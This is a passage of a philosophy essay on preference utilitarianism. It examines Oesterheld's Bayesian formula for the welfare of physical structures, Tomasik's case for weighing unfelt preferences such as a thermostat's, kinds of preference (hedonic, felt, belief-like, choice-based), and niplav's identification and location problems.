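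4. *Ask how well each goal explains the structure.* Imagine a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u, and work out how likely that agent would be to put this structure here at this moment.
5. *Apply Bayes' rule* to find how probable each goal is, given the structure:

   P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) ÷ P(s)

6. *Add everything up.* The welfare of a structure is the average utility of the history, weighted by these probabilities:

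   W(s) = Σ P(u | s) × u(h)

   The value of the history is the total welfare of all structures at all moments.

Suppose there are only three hypotheses about our heater: it wants a warm room, it wants a cold one, or it is indifferent. The numbers below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability beforehand | Chance of choosing the heater | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a warm room | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.75 |
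| Wants a cold room | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.024, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. If getting the right temperature is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the heater's welfare is 0.75 in a warm room and 0 in a cold one.

Someone who wants warmth has no more reason to choose a rock than someone who wants cold. If the rock has a probability of 0.01 under all three hypotheses, their probabilities stay at 0.2 for wanting warmth, 0.2 for wanting cold and 0.6 for wanting neither. The rock's welfare is then 0.2 whether the room is warm or cold, so it makes no difference to what we should do. This is roughly what Oesterheld hopes for, since he relies on meaningless structures mostly getting utility functions that give every outcome the same value.

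This result is sensitive to the probabilities, though. If the first two were 0.21 and 0.19 instead, each rock would favour a warm room by 0.02, and about 40 rocks would together count for as much as the heater. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. Overlapping structures could make this worse, because even a patch of 10 cells contains 1,023 sets of cells, each of which counts.

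Another problem is that the method treats "this structure has goal u" as equivalent to "something with goal u chose this structure". Someone who wanted Nora to stay dry might give her an umbrella, but that doesn't mean the umbrella wants her to stay dry. Oesterheld makes the substitution deliberately, because he thinks a purely physical world contains no further fact about a structure's "true intentions" for the formula to estimate.

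The approach also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is roughly rational. This assumption excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's perfectly irrational planners, but it may lead us to misread people who regularly act against their own wishes. It doesn't determine how strongly anyone prefers anything, since doubling all of someone's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles her influence on the total. Oesterheld sets this problem aside. He also admits that nobody could compute the result, even for a toy universe, and that the infinite sum may have no definite value.

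### Ten million thermostats and a mouse

Oesterheld leaves feeling out of his formula. He notes that sentience and personhood are very hard to define for arbitrary physical systems, and that counting everything to some degree is simpler. Brian Tomasik, whose comments helped Oesterheld systematise the proposal, explores a similar idea in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*. Tomasik would give a thermostat's preference for 22.5 degrees some weight, but so little that he would rather frustrate ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds.

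Tomasik thinks an animal's extra complexity, including its memories, feelings and higher-level thoughts, may add moral weight. Oesterheld's formula instead gives a structure more influence when its behaviour points clearly to one goal, and it favours simple goals from the start. Depending on the probabilities and utilities we choose, a thermostat could therefore outweigh a person who is torn between several things. That seems backwards, and it suggests that our confidence in identifying a preference is a poor measure of how much the preference matters.

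Tomasik's main argument for counting unfelt preferences is the Golden Rule. He cares more about reducing suffering than about being happy. If other people wanted only to make him happy, they would remove his concern for suffering from his brain and fill him with drugs. He wants them to respect what he cares about instead, so he thinks he should respect what they care about, whatever it is. He would give some weight even to the preferences of aliens who wanted above all to compute the digits of pi.

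A friend replied that something without feelings is no more valuable than a rock. Tomasik answered that the thing it wants is valuable to *it*. But this answer assumes that things can be valuable to a being with no experiences, which is what the friend doubts. Tomasik is more inclined to care about non-conscious aliens than about corporations, though both pursue goals, and he suggests this may be because he can more easily imagine being the alien. When we imagine being someone, we usually imagine having experiences, so his greater concern for the aliens may depend on imagining feelings they don't have.

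The Golden Rule better supports a different claim, that frustrating a conscious person's preference can be bad even if she never finds out. Suppose you read a friend's private diary while she is in the shower, and she never knows. She doesn't feel any worse, but you have still done something she wanted you not to do. The friend is conscious even though she doesn't feel the frustration, so someone can object to reading the diary without also holding that a thermostat's preferences matter morally.

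### Which of the smoker's preferences count?

Many conscious people also have conflicting preferences. One way to sort them is to divide a person's welfare into four kinds of state. The smoker who wishes she didn't smoke has all four, while the radio man has only the fourth.

| Kind of state | What it involves | The smoker | The radio man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic state | Feeling good or bad | Barely enjoys the cigarette | Nothing |
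| Felt desire | Feeling a pull towards or away from something | Craves it | Nothing |
| Belief-like preference | Judging one thing to be better than another | Thinks it would be better to quit | Nothing |
| Choice-based preference | What someone chooses or would choose | Lights the cigarette | Turns on the radio |

The author who drew this division thinks that the first three plausibly matter for their own sake and that choice-based preferences matter little, if at all. People with locked-in syndrome can make very few choices because they can barely move, but their lives don't matter less to them for that reason. The author also imagines a conscious being that makes and carries out plans, although nothing feels good or bad to it and it doesn't believe that anything matters. It is hard to say what we would deprive it of by interrupting its plans.

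The philosopher Chris Heathwood describes a similar being that wins at chess without enthusiasm and doesn't mind losing. The radio man belongs in the same group. If this is right, defining preferences by their effects works best for identifying those with the weakest moral claim on other people.

Belief-like preferences more plausibly matter morally even without pleasure or pain. Chalmers has discussed "philosophical Vulcans", conscious beings who have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings but still think some things are worth doing. Most of us would hesitate to destroy a Vulcan's life work. Although the Vulcan wouldn't suffer, she would judge that she had lost something important.

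Felt desires don't always deserve much weight either. Derek Parfit imagined giving someone a drug that makes her wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose. The desire isn't unpleasant if she satisfies it promptly, the dose gives her no pleasure, and she will never run out. If each satisfied desire made her life better, the drug would benefit her every day, yet many people would think it made her life worse. Parfit used the case to argue for counting preferences about one's life as a whole. On that view, the smoker's wish to quit could outweigh her daily cravings, but we would then have to decide which of her judgements about her whole life are the considered ones.

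### Must a preference be conscious to matter?

One argument for counting only conscious preferences treats a preference as conscious if its owner could become aware of it. Your preference to stay alive was conscious a moment ago, even though you probably weren't thinking about it. The argument measures a preference's strength by how strongly it tends to attract its owner's attention. A thermostat can't pay attention to anything, so all its preferences have a strength of zero.

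The argument relies on Michael Graziano's theory of consciousness, in which the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention and we experience that model as awareness. Any being with the right sort of attention would then be conscious, and any preferences a being had without it would have zero strength.

One reader objected that brains need attention only because they can't process everything at once. An AI that could think about all its goals in parallel might not need it, and it seems strange that our preferences should matter because of our limitations. The argument's author replied that an animal might have evolved wings because it couldn't run fast enough to escape, and its wings would be no less useful. This shows that a limitation can produce a valuable ability, but not that attention is the only measure of a preference's strength. We could also measure how much a system gives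 up to get what it wants, and by that measure a heater running at full power has a preference with some strength. People who think the heater's preference doesn't matter therefore need an independent reason to care about consciousness.

If sophisticated agents are always conscious, we may rarely have to decide whether preferences without feelings matter morally. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay discusses Murray Shanahan's suggestion that coping with a completely new situation requires many parts of the brain to work together, and that this cooperation produces consciousness. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disagrees, at least in theory. He points to mathematically ideal problem-solvers that don't need anything like a concept of consciousness. If he is right, there could be very capable agents with clear preferences and no feelings, and we would have to decide what we owe them.

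### Which things have preferences, and where are they?

niplav (2023), who is critical of preference utilitarianism, separates two problems that a moral theory of this kind inherits. The *identification problem* is to say which physical systems have preferences. If behaviour alone decides, every system has some, and any system in equilibrium has already satisfied them. The *location problem* is to say where in a system its preferences are.

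One possible answer to the first problem is that we know an agent when we see one. niplav replies that evolution also looks much like an agent, but nobody thinks we ought to fill warehouses with copies of DNA for its benefit. A defender of the definition by effects can question whether evolution passes the stricter tests, or accept that it has a preference of some sort but deny that this preference matters morally, because evolution doesn't feel anything or think that anything is worthwhile. The second reply separates having a preference from having a moral claim, so an account of preferences doesn't have to settle both.

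The same answer only partly deals with another of niplav's objections. If we should create as many satisfied preferences as possible, we might have to fill the world with whatever most strongly prefers to exist, which could be a tiny web of diamond. Counting only conscious preferences might rule out the diamond, but it doesn't rule out breeding people who desperately want to exist and aren't especially happy. The philosopher Christoph Fehige handles this objection better by holding that we should satisfy the preferences people have, but have no duty to create new people with satisfied preferences.

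The location problem remains when parts of a person disagree, even though a preference could belong to Nora as a whole rather than to any particular part of her brain. Tomasik compares a decision to an election among groups of neurons. If 55 per cent of the votes favour staying up to answer a message and 45 per cent favour going to bed, the preference for staying up is fairly weak, with a net lead of 10 percentage points. It may not matter whether we count the separate votes or only the lead.

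It does matter if tampering makes a mind act against what most of its parts want. Tomasik imagines an artificial mind in which the signal from its emotional centre is reversed on the way to the part that controls action. It pursues suffering, although most of it wants the suffering to stop. He would side with the parts that suffer. Applied to an ordinary person, the same reasoning could justify a lot of interference. Suppose we could tell that Nora's neurons, taken together, would accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a day at an amusement park, but Nora says no. Tomasik feels some sympathy for the neurons that would miss out, but his intuition is that we still shouldn't kick her.
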